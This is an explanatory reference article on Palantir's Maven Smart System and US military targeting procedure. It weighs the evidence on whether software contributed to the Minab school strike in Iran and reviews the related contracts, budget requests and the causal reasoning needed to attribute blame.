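# Palantir's software in military and intelligence targeting: what the evidence shows about its role in operations

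## Palantir, its military products and how a target is chosen

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies, civilian government departments and private firms. Its Maven Smart System (MSS) is the US military's main targeting software, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. Journalists and officials have linked Palantir's products to many operations, from the 2019 raid in which the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. During that war an American missile struck a school in the town of Minab and killed more than a hundred people, most of them children. Within days critics were blaming artificial intelligence. Whether such a charge is justified depends on what Palantir sells, how much of the system others supply, and the long staff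 process that precedes a strike.

### The company and what it sells

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, started Palantir in 2003 with Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen, Joe Lonsdale and Nathan Gettings. The name comes from the seeing stones in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. Thiel later said the aim was to fight terrorism with the kind of software PayPal used to spot fraud, while preserving civil liberties. Venture investors showed little interest, and Thiel and his fund covered most of the initial cost of about $30 million. In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture capital firm, put in about $2 million. It also introduced the founders to working analysts from the intelligence agencies, which was probably worth more than its money. For about two years, the company kept rebuilding its product around what those analysts asked for. A leaked document from 2013 listed at least twelve US government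 customers, including the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command.

These customers bought data-integration software, which joins records from many sources into one searchable picture of people, places and events. For example, one agency may hold a phone number from an intercepted call, another a vehicle registration, and a third an informant's report about a house. While the records sit in separate databases, in different formats and behind different passwords, nobody may notice that they all concern the same man. The software links the records, translates them into a shared set of types (person, vehicle, building, meeting) and lets an analyst search them or view them on a map. Engineers call the shared set of types an ontology.

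Customers generally supply the data and keep the rights to it, and Palantir's software combines and displays it. Combining records does not verify them. If an agency has recorded a building as a barracks and it is now a clinic, the combined picture will show a barracks in the right place on the map, and the entry will look reliable. Integration can help expose such an error because it may put conflicting sources on one screen, but someone still has to notice the conflict and question it.

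Palantir released Gotham, its product for intelligence and defence users, in 2008. Foundry came later and serves mainly civilian and commercial customers. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects a customer's own data to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that can summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary language. These three products make up the Palantir platform, on which the company builds its military products, including MSS.

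### Project Maven, MSS and the models

News reports often use "Maven" for several different things. The sentence "Maven identified the target" might mean that an image-recognition model drew a box around a vehicle, that an officer worked through a list on a Palantir screen, or that some unit in a large Pentagon programme took part.

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence, beginning with drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more than the available analysts could watch. For comparison, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington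 think tank. Maven used computer vision, AI that finds and labels objects in pictures. People had to train it by labelling examples by hand, and they had labelled about 150,000 images by December 2017.

Google was an early partner in Maven, but many of its employees protested when they learned of the work, and the company withdrew in 2018. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the programme's main industrial partner since. ECS Federal, a government contractor, has been the primary support contractor since 2017 and led the integration of the AI. At least 21 companies have had some part in Maven, including Amazon, Microsoft, Maxar and the weapons maker Anduril.

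Palantir built the MSS software for the programme. It puts many intelligence feeds onto one map and lets military staff move from looking at an object to planning a strike on it without changing systems. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who was one of Maven's first leaders, said in a March 2026 interview that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Palantir keeps the rights to the underlying platform, while the government owns the Maven-specific logic built on it.

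The computer-vision models are separate from MSS, but MSS displays their results as yellow boxes around possible targets. Several firms have worked on the models, and since 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon agency that makes maps and interprets satellite imagery, has been responsible for producing them. A wrong label in Palantir's display may therefore come from a model that Palantir did not make.

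Palantir added language models last. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's model, Claude, onto classified networks through AIP. According to CSIS, Claude then powered the language functions of MSS. The arrangement broke down in 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move off Claude within six months. Which language model was available to the staff behind a particular strike therefore depends on the date of the strike.

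Control within the Pentagon has also shifted. From 2022 the NGA handled imagery and the vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that work with text. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered all oversight of MSS moved to the AI office.

### From nomination to strike

American staffs chose targets by a set procedure long before MSS, and the software now runs inside that procedure. The fullest public description of it is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the services. In 2018 staff used many separate programs, none of which covered the whole process. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that work that used to take eight or nine systems was now done in one. The manual gives commanders the power to decide,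 and combining the systems does not by itself change that.

The commander of an operation first sets objectives and priorities. Intelligence staff, national agencies and the air, land and naval commands then nominate targets that would serve those objectives. Each nomination gets an electronic folder, where analysts record what the site is, what it does for the enemy and exactly where a weapon should hit. The National Security Agency supplies intercepts, the NGA supplies imagery, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies analysis that combines all kinds of sources. An officer using MSS can start from an object that a vision model has detected. Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the software can also suggest targets. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing the models' labels.

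After a target is nominated, a commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it by examining whether the site is what the target folder describes. Vetting is optional, and commanders request it when the risk of a wrong description is high or when a site may serve both civilians and soldiers. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the work would overload the agencies. A commander can still go ahead if the agencies doubt the description. Every target must be validated, however. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fire). The site can then go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if some kinds of attack on it are prohibited.

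Errors in describing targets are a known hazard. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) cites a Pentagon manual that warns, in bold type, that neglecting due diligence in developing targets can cause strategic damage. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law) attributes some civilian casualties to decision-makers misunderstanding the intelligence or how certain it is.

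The folders rely on the target database, the military's official record of sites and what they are. In the 2018 manual, this is the Modernized Integrated Database. Intelligence agencies maintain it, and copies are replicated among hundreds of points on military networks. Each site has an identifying number, coordinates and a five-digit category code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for a civilian primary or secondary school. Palantir does not decide which code a building gets. Software that reads the database uses the code as recorded, as does every later step that relies on it.

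That code affects the no-strike list, which names protected places, such as schools, hospitals and mosques, that forces may not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) assigns the list to the regional command, which for the Middle East is US Central Command (CENTCOM). The head of that command approves the list, and a coordinator should manage it. The DIA supplies the data on schools and religious sites, and its medical intelligence centre supplies the data on hospitals. Staff can draw up a first version by searching the database for the protected category codes. The search will therefore miss a school that is still filed under a military code or was never entered.

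Commands have other ways to catch such a site. Everyone involved in the process must report protected places, and a command may put one on the no-strike list before anyone has verified it if it seems to be at risk. If a school is inside a military base, analysts must give it its own record and assume that it is a working school unless they have confirmed otherwise. The base then goes on the target list and the school on the no-strike list. Both may have the same identifying number, so that only the category code, a suffix and usually the name distinguish them. Whenever one of the lists changes, the command must compare it with the others. A school can lose its protection, for example if the enemy stores weapons in it, but the command must take it off the no-strike list before anyone may strike it.

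Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, advise during much of this work on whether a site is a lawful objective. Under the law of war, the site must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. The lawyers also advise on proportionality, which requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct advantage the commander anticipates. The commander decides whether to attack. Because the lawyers depend largely on the target folder, their legal reasoning can be sound even when the folder describes a building incorrectly.

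Next, specialists match weapons to the target using government models of what each munition does to each kind of structure, and certified analysts estimate the likely harm to civilians nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out five increasingly detailed levels of this analysis, the last of which estimates casualties using population tables from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Two provisions limit what this stage can catch. First, commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander extends the limit because nothing seems to have changed, but according to a footnote, the limit does not set how often anyone must refresh the database. Second, the 2015 revision reworded the analysts' opening question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily their job. They work out who is near the target and largely rely on others to identify the target itself. At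 this stage MSS can rank the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a person picks among them.

The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, or delegates that task to a subordinate. If the expected civilian harm exceeds set limits, the decision goes up to the secretary of defence or the president. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, nobody may make such a decision by a numerical process alone.

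Orders go out to the units, which do their own detailed planning. Former military officials told Albergotti that human reviewers look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for a closer check, in which computer vision compares satellite images for changes, so this check depends on a person first seeing something odd. If it becomes apparent at any point that the target is not lawful, the forces must cancel or suspend the attack. An operator can send the strike order from the same screen in MSS and then watch the result through drone or satellite feeds.

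After a strike, analysts assess the damage, how well the weapons worked and whether civilians were harmed, and may recommend another. Their reports go back into the databases as part of the record for later targeting.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The full process described above applies to deliberate targets, which staff choose and vet in advance. These are usually fixed sites and may have been on file for years. American analysts have compiled CENTCOM's target list over decades. Dynamic targets are those that forces find or confirm during operations. They often move, like a missile launcher on a truck or a commander in a car.

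Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing, and a target's mobility is only a rough guide to which one applies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. A target is deliberate if planners can get it into the regular schedule of air missions, which they can do with most mobile targets. A building first noticed this morning is a dynamic target if the commander wants to hit it today.

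For dynamic targets, the staff compress the procedure into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The term "kill chain" usually refers to this sequence. Sensors pick up something of interest, analysts confirm what and where it is, and the sensors keep it in view while officers check the rules, estimate civilian harm, select a weapon and obtain approval. After the strike, analysts assess the result. The legal standards are the same as for a deliberate target, and staff must still check the target against the no-strike list. But the Joint Chiefs accept that analysts may have described a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. They also advise commanders to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance, and to delegate authority to lower levels where that saves time. One armed aircraft with good sensors may carry out nearly the whole sequence with a much shorter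 approval process.

According to Albergotti, the military's AI at present mostly helps with unknown or moving targets rather than with fixed sites already on file. Strikes on these dynamic targets rely largely on fresh data from drones, satellites and intercepts, and the typical danger is that a model, or the person checking it, identifies the target hastily or wrongly. With a deliberate target, the danger is more that nobody has rechecked an old record. In a 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs described a similar problem with weather data that pass from machine to machine, where an officer may act on a reading without knowing that it has expired or whether a forecaster ever looked at it.

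Speed affects deliberate targets too. A prepared list may take years to compile, but software that cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes lets a staff process far more of the list in a day, and the same people must review each target before the aircraft leave. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, with help from MSS. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

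## What would have to be shown to say that software caused a strike

Shanahan's warning was about a whole staff working at speed, but a critic who blames the software for a particular strike has to show much more. A sentence such as "the strike used Maven" can mean several things, some much harder to prove than others, and it is easy to move from a weak claim to a strong one without noticing. The list below separates these claims. It was written for this reference, and no court or manual uses it.

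1. The customer holds a licence for the software.
2. The units in the operation had the software.
3. Somebody used it somewhere in the operation.
4. It handled this target.
5. Its output shaped the decision.
6. Without it, the strike or the harm would not have happened.
7. The vendor is at fault, and not the supplier of the data or the user.

### Why none of the claims follows from the one before

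A contract for Palantir's software does not establish that a particular unit used it. A defence ministry can buy licences that never reach the unit, and a contract that names a program may cover other work. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract, the most that the Pentagon may spend under it, passed $1 billion in May 2025, but according to CSIS, work on the Maven Smart System (MSS) was added to that contract only in the autumn. A unit that has the software may also keep using older tools that its staff know.

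Claim 3 is well supported for the war on Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported senior American officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. This does not establish whether the software handled any given target. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo cites New York Times reporting that the attack on the school did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions, and concludes that Claude was "unlikely the primary cause" of the error. "Not necessarily" leaves the question open, but Bo treats it as nearly closed, the reverse of the usual mistake of overstating the software's role. Bo's conclusion also concerns only the language model, a late addition to MSS.

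The United States has publicly linked the software to particular strikes once. On the night of 2 February 2024, its forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify where there might be threats. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, calls this the first such American declaration about individual strikes. Moore's statement establishes claim 4 for some of those targets, though outsiders cannot tell which. A possible threat is a lead for an analyst to investigate, so the statement does not show how much the software influenced the decision to strike any one target.

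A target counts as handled if it passed through the software at any stage, and some stages matter much less than others. If a commander chooses a bridge weeks in advance and staff enter it into MSS only to send out the strike order, the software has handled the target but has only put out what the staff typed in. The website Developments Today did not distinguish between handling a target and generating one when it wrote that MSS had "generated" the target at Minab. The same article also traced the mistake to an old entry in the target database.

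An officer may also use the software's output to reach a decision they would have reached without it. For example, they may pick a building from a ranked list on the screen when the same building was on an older list they would otherwise have used.

A strike could depend on the software without the software being faulty. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security, a preliminary American inquiry attributed the Minab strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. If so, the software may have displayed exactly what the government gave it, and a critic of the vendor would need a further argument, for instance that the display should have shown how old the record was.

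A later claim does not always depend on the earlier ones. Claim 6 can be true while claim 5 is false, because software that saves staff time may lead to a strike that staff would not otherwise have had time for, without changing what anyone thought about the building.

### An invented campaign

Every figure in this example is invented. An air force carries out 10,000 strikes, and 9,500 of them pass through the targeting software. In 0.4 percent of strikes, the force hits something it should not have hit. The starting assumption is that the software makes no difference, so the same strikes would have gone wrong without it.

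In this example, the software was "involved" in 38 of the 40 errors. It was also involved in 95 percent of the strikes without errors, and by assumption it did not change the risk of error in any strike. A reporter who checked every case could still truthfully write that the software had a part in 95 percent of the errors.

Now suppose that without the software the staff could have prepared only 5,000 strikes. At the same error rate, these would have produced 20 errors. The other 20 resulted from the added volume, so claim 6 holds for them, even though each strike was exactly as risky as before. An investigator might be able to say roughly which 20, because staffs work from a prioritised list and would probably have struck the targets near the top anyway and never reached those near the bottom. This reasoning assumes that a slower campaign would have been a smaller one. If it would simply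 have lasted longer, the software only made the errors happen sooner. That may still matter a great deal, because a missile that hits a school during lessons is likely to kill more people than one that hits it at night, and a few more weeks might have given someone time to notice the playground.

Suppose instead that the number of strikes stays at 10,000 but the software makes errors more likely, so that 0.6 percent of the strikes it handles go wrong, against 0.4 percent of the rest. The strikes it handles then include 57 errors. At the lower rate there would have been 38, so 19, or a third, are excess. No one could say which 19, because each of the 57 has its own history, such as an old photograph or a misread label, and the percentages don't show which errors would not have occurred without the software.

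### What the excess share assumes

The third comes from a formula that epidemiologists use for diseases, (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two error rates. Here RR is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the formula gives 0.5/1.5, or one third. People often read the result as the probability that the exposure caused a particular case. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a version of this reading as a common fallacy, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved the exact conditions under which the reading is correct.

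One requirement is that the two groups of strikes would have had the same error rate without the software. Statisticians call a failure here confounding, and in targeting it is almost certain. The same observed rates could arise whether staff use the software for easy, fixed sites and work on the hard ones by hand, or do the opposite. If the easy sites would have gone wrong only 0.2 percent of the time without the software, it is responsible for two thirds of the errors in the strikes it handled, not one third. If staff instead gave it hard cases that would have gone wrong 0.6 percent of the time anyway, it caused no excess errors.

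The formula also assumes that the software never prevents an error, which is an odd assumption about a product that armies buy partly to avoid mistakes. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption, the excess share is only a lower bound. In the invented campaign, the software could have caused anywhere from 19 to all 57 of the errors, because it might have prevented all 38 of the old errors and introduced 57 new ones. That extreme is implausible, but software could plausibly prevent some errors and cause others. If it prevented ten and caused ten, the error rate would not change and the formula would give zero. So an unchanged error rate would not rule out that the software caused a particular strike.

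*Causal models in epidemiology* points out that the usual formulas miss cases that an exposure only brings forward. If the force would have hit the same 38 buildings by mistake without the software, but ten of them a week later, the software caused or hastened 29 errors, and the formula still counts 19.

Some courts have turned the formula into a rule of thumb. If an exposure doubles the risk, the excess share reaches one half, and a judge can call causation more probable than not. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) reports that a federal court in California required such a doubling in a 2004 case about silicone breast implants. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time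 and human analysts 84 percent. The error rates of 40 and 16 percent give a ratio of 2.5 and an excess share of 60 percent, but this does not show that Maven caused a strike, because the data cover only the identification of objects, before any vetting, legal review or approval. Developments Today nevertheless presented Maven's 60 percent identification rate as its targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign.

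Even perfect knowledge of the software's error rates would not show whether it caused a particular strike. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that the drug can cause diabetes, which is general causation, and that it had done so in their own cases, which is specific causation. The court accepted the general claim for the highest dose only, and rejected the specific claim in both test cases. Trials can in principle settle the general question, but settling the specific one requires knowing what would have happened to the same woman without the drug, which nobody can observe. Dawid and Musio therefore speak of an "interval of ambiguity", which knowledge of the mechanism can narrow. For a strike, the equivalent of that knowledge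 would be system logs showing who opened the target folder, what was on the screen, and whether anyone had already chosen the building.

### Several causes at once

The test in claim 6 is what lawyers call the "but for" test: would the harm have occurred but for this factor? It needs a definite alternative, and "without the software" could mean several things. The staff might have gone back to the eight or nine older systems, bought a rival product, or used MSS with a warning on every old record. Dawid and Musio make the same point about the drug: comparing a high dose with none may give a different answer from comparing it with half as much. A critic who says that the software caused a strike should therefore specify the alternative.

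Most accidents have several but-for causes. Suppose a building's record is out of date, the software puts the building high on a list, an analyst does not look at a new photograph, and an officer approves the strike. If correcting any one of these would have stopped the strike, all four are causes in the full sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats this as the ordinary case, in which English and American courts commonly hold each culpable party liable even though others contributed. The popular question of whether "AI or humans" caused a strike is therefore badly put, because there is no fixed 100 percent of causation to divide between them. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, all reported by a Bloomberg investigation,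 but the title mentions only AI.

The but-for test breaks down when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that two factors were each enough to produce it. For example, the software might recommend a building because of an old record, while a planner working by hand puts the same building on the strike list because of the same record. The strike would still have happened if either one had been absent, so by this test neither caused it. That seems wrong, and courts do not accept that result for two culpable acts that were each sufficient. They are much more lenient with omissions. If nobody updated the record and the reviewer never opened it, correcting either failure alone would have changed nothing, and according to the encyclopedia, courts mostly find no liability in such cases. Many of the alleged failures in targeting are omissions of this kind. In the planner example, the test does still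 identify the old record as a cause, because without it neither the software nor the planner would have chosen the building.

If the software proposes a building as a target on Monday and an analyst would have proposed it on Tuesday, the software has pre-empted the analyst, and courts treat the factor that acted first as the cause. Courts also tend to excuse an act that lowered the risk of a harm, even if the particular harm would not have occurred without it. The same reasoning would apply to software that halved the number of errors but added a few new ones. A defender's claim that it reduced errors and an accuser's claim that it caused some would both be accurate.

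### Presence as proof of contribution

*US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is an example of the argument from presence. According to the entry, Maven "directly contributed to a lethal strike on a civilian target". Its evidence is that the system sped up the kill chain and generated recommendations on the first day of the war. Those facts are about the campaign and support only claim 3. Showing that Maven contributed to the strike requires claim 5 or 6. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) acknowledges that humans make the final decisions but still finds a direct contribution, because the software sped up and informed those decisions. By that standard, military lawyers also contributed to nearly every error in the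 war, because they inform the decisions too.

Language models wrote both entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, models sort news reports into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and another model writes the summary from three articles. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report. Its definition of an incident includes any use of AI that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. That breadth is sensible for a monitor meant to miss nothing, but a model that applies the definition to a report about an AI-assisted campaign will count almost every death as an AI incident. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after about four days, while inquiries take months. Both entries repeat press reports, so they are not two independent sources.

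The argument's conclusion may still be true. If the software allowed many more strikes, it contributed to errors through the added strikes, as in the invented campaign. Showing this would require an estimate of how many strikes there would have been without the software, and neither entry includes one. The software's presence alone does rule out the defence that it had nothing to do with the operation.

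### Silence as proof of use

By contrast, Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* notes that no one will say whether Maven had a part in the school strike, and takes this refusal as a sign that it did: "Otherwise, they'd deny it."

Reasoning this way can be sound. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) sets out when silence is evidence for a claim. It is evidence to the extent that silence is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, and the higher the ratio of the two likelihoods, the stronger the evidence. The ratio is high when the silent party knows the answer, would like to deny the claim, and cannot comfortably lie. In the paper's experiment, 325 people read short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about a tax reform. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior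 member, and when the question came in a parliament where lying was illegal. Their average answers closely matched the model's predictions.

The Pentagon does not fit these conditions well. Its spokesmen may not have known the answer in the first weeks. It is unclear whether they wanted to deny the software's involvement, because a denial would have left the blame with officers and intelligence agencies. The government also does not always keep quiet when the facts are awkward, and the lack of a denial means less when officials are willing to deny things against the evidence. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the initial inquiry appeared to point to American forces. Months later President Trump, who said he had not read the Pentagon's report, told reporters "I don't think it was us", according to AP (2026).

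Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny a claim, a policy that works only if they apply it whether or not the claim is true. If an agency denied false claims and declined to comment only on true ones, each refusal would confirm the claim. The policy dates to a journalist's request about the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" having the information, according to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), part of the US National Archives.

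Suppose, again with invented figures, that officials decline to comment on 90 percent of the strikes that the software handled and on 80 percent of the others. A refusal to comment then multiplies the odds that the software was used by only 1.125. Someone who began at 50 percent should move to 53 percent. Someone who knew that 95 percent of all strikes went through the software should move from 95 percent to a little under 96, and nearly all of that confidence comes from knowing how common the software was. Truthdig's guess may well have been right. By October 2026 Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though an unpublished Pentagon inquiry still left AI's role unresolved. Bloomberg's reporting is far better evidence than the refusal to comment.

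An obvious objection is that this standard rewards secrecy, because the Pentagon could avoid accountability by withholding its logs and then citing the lack of proof. The International Court of Justice faced the same difficulty in *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and 45 people died. The court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof, but did entitle Britain to "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had protested about the British fleet but never about the mines, and had opened no investigation. Naval experts also reported that lookouts on the coast must have seen the minelaying. The court concluded from this evidence that Albania knew of the mines. It refused to find that Albania had laid them or colluded with whoever did,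 because so grave a charge required more certainty.

American judges have reasoned in much the same way about drone strikes. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, an appeals court ruled that the CIA could not refuse to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all discussed the strikes in public. The judges inferred that the CIA had an interest in drone strikes and documents about them, but not that it flew the drones.

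This reasoning helps critics a fair amount with claim 4. Officials have said that they relied on MSS throughout the campaign, and they control the records, so it is reasonable to presume that the system handled a given target until they show otherwise. Their silence would be significant further evidence if it were selective, for example if the Pentagon regularly stated that MSS had no part in a strike and then declined to say so about one. Silence cannot establish claim 6, because even an official with every log would have to work out what the staff would have done without the software. Holding the refusal to publish against Palantir under claim 7 would penalise the company for the Pentagon's decision.

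## Contracts, budgets and company filings

The logs that would show how Palantir's software was used in operations are secret, but many records of its purchase are public. The Pentagon announces its larger contracts and sends Congress detailed budget books. Palantir has filed annual reports with American regulators since it listed its shares in 2020. Because officials and executives have to answer for much of this material, it is the most dependable evidence of who Palantir's military customers are. But it covers only purchases, and press accounts of a purchase often claim much more than these records show.

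### The Army's intelligence system and the lawsuit

Palantir won its first big Army programme after suing the Army. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army was developing its own system for combining intelligence, the Distributed Common Ground System–Army. Some units in Afghanistan found it hard to use and asked for Palantir's software instead. In 2015 the Army invited bids to develop the next version, on terms that did not allow companies to offer finished products. Palantir sued in June 2016.

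That October Judge Marian Blank Horn of the US Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir. A 1994 law requires agencies to consider whether a commercial product could meet their needs before they pay for a new one, and the Army had not done so properly. Horn barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had. An appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2018. By then the Army had chosen Palantir and the defence contractor Raytheon to compete for a replacement worth up to $876 million over ten years. It picked Palantir in March 2019.

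The courts ruled on how the Army ran a purchase. They did not find that Palantir's software was better than the Army's or had worked in combat, although people sometimes cite the case as if they had.

### The Maven contract

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for MSS with a ceiling of $480 million. Company executives told reporters that it would first cover five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025), these were Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Command. The Army then signed a separate $99.8 million contract to extend MSS beyond the combatant commands. According to the notice, which Defense Daily reprinted, this contract covers user licences, support and hardware until September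 2029. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion.

The last step raised the limit on spending under the contract, although *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025) describes it as an increase in spending. An Army official told DefenseScoop that the higher ceiling anticipated future demand and that "No acquisition decisions have been made." Indefinite-delivery contracts like this one fix the terms and a maximum, and the government commits money only when it places an order.

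HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, valued the orders at $328.9 million in September 2025. The Pentagon had committed $292.7 million of that, or 23 percent of the ceiling. The database's summary mistakenly gives the larger figure as the amount committed.

The record is worth going through entry by entry, since it includes the text of both Pentagon notices.

| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
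|---|---|---|
| Seller: Palantir USG Inc., sole source | Palantir's government subsidiary won the contract without a competitor | Whether another firm could have done the work |
| Buyer: Army Contracting Command, with money from the Chief Digital and AI Office | Which offices signed and paid | Who uses the software |
| Follow-on to "successful" prototypes | The Pentagon had tried earlier versions and wanted more | What the trials measured, and how well the software did |
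| Product: MSS prototype (2024), MSS software licences (2025) | What the Pentagon bought | Which functions a given user has, and for what work |
| Fixed price, with a ceiling of $1.275 billion | The most the Pentagon may order | What it will spend |
| Work locations and funding to be set in each order | The notice covers no particular unit | Every unit, place and operation |
| Main place of work so far: Palo Alto, California | Palantir does the largest share of the ordered work there | Where the users are |
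| Orders possible from May 2024 to May 2029 | The contract was in force when the war on Iran began | Whether anyone in that war used a licence bought under it |
| $292.7 million committed by September 2025 | The Pentagon placed real orders | What each order bought |

The row on work locations limits what the other rows can show. The notice would read the same whether officers at CENTCOM built their strike lists in MSS every day or every licence went to a training school. Palantir's executives told reporters that CENTCOM was among the first five commands, but the notices do not include this.

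The Pentagon's contract notice of May 2024 already lists MSS as the product, although CSIS dates the addition of MSS work to autumn 2025. The notice is the better authority, so the Pentagon was buying MSS under this contract well over a year before the war.

### The programme of record and the budget request

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a programme of record by the end of September, in the same memo that moved its oversight to the AI office. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was "as permanent a position as a program can get", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2, or Combined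 Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a more practical reason for the change. Under the new status, the services are to organise training and maintenance, and she blamed the lack of formal training on MSS not having had that status. If she is right, American forces began the war with a targeting system for which the services had not yet set up formal training. The change of status came after the opening strikes, so it cannot have affected them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was already using the software when Feinberg wrote.

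The label had also been used earlier. Palantir said in a 2024 press release that Project Maven had become a programme of record at the NGA in 2023, and the Marine Corps was already calling MSS a "Joint Program of Record" in a September 2025 message. The earlier status apparently applied to the NGA's wider Maven programme. A document from before March 2026 that uses the phrase for MSS is therefore not evidence that the software had its own budget line.

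According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the Pentagon's Mission Command Applications programme had planned spending of about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS. It planned to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

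The press most often cites $2.3 billion, which CSIS explains is the combined request for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a companion battle-management system. That request covers one year, and five years at the planned rate would cost at least $9.6 billion. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* wrongly gives the $2.3 billion as a five-year total and compares it with the $1.3 billion that Maven supposedly received "through 2029". The $1.3 billion is the contract ceiling, not a grant of funds.

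A budget request is only a proposal, since Congress decides what to grant. Not all the money would go to Palantir, because the programme also pays for cloud computing and for other companies to build applications that run on MSS.

### Enterprise licences, resellers and secret purchases

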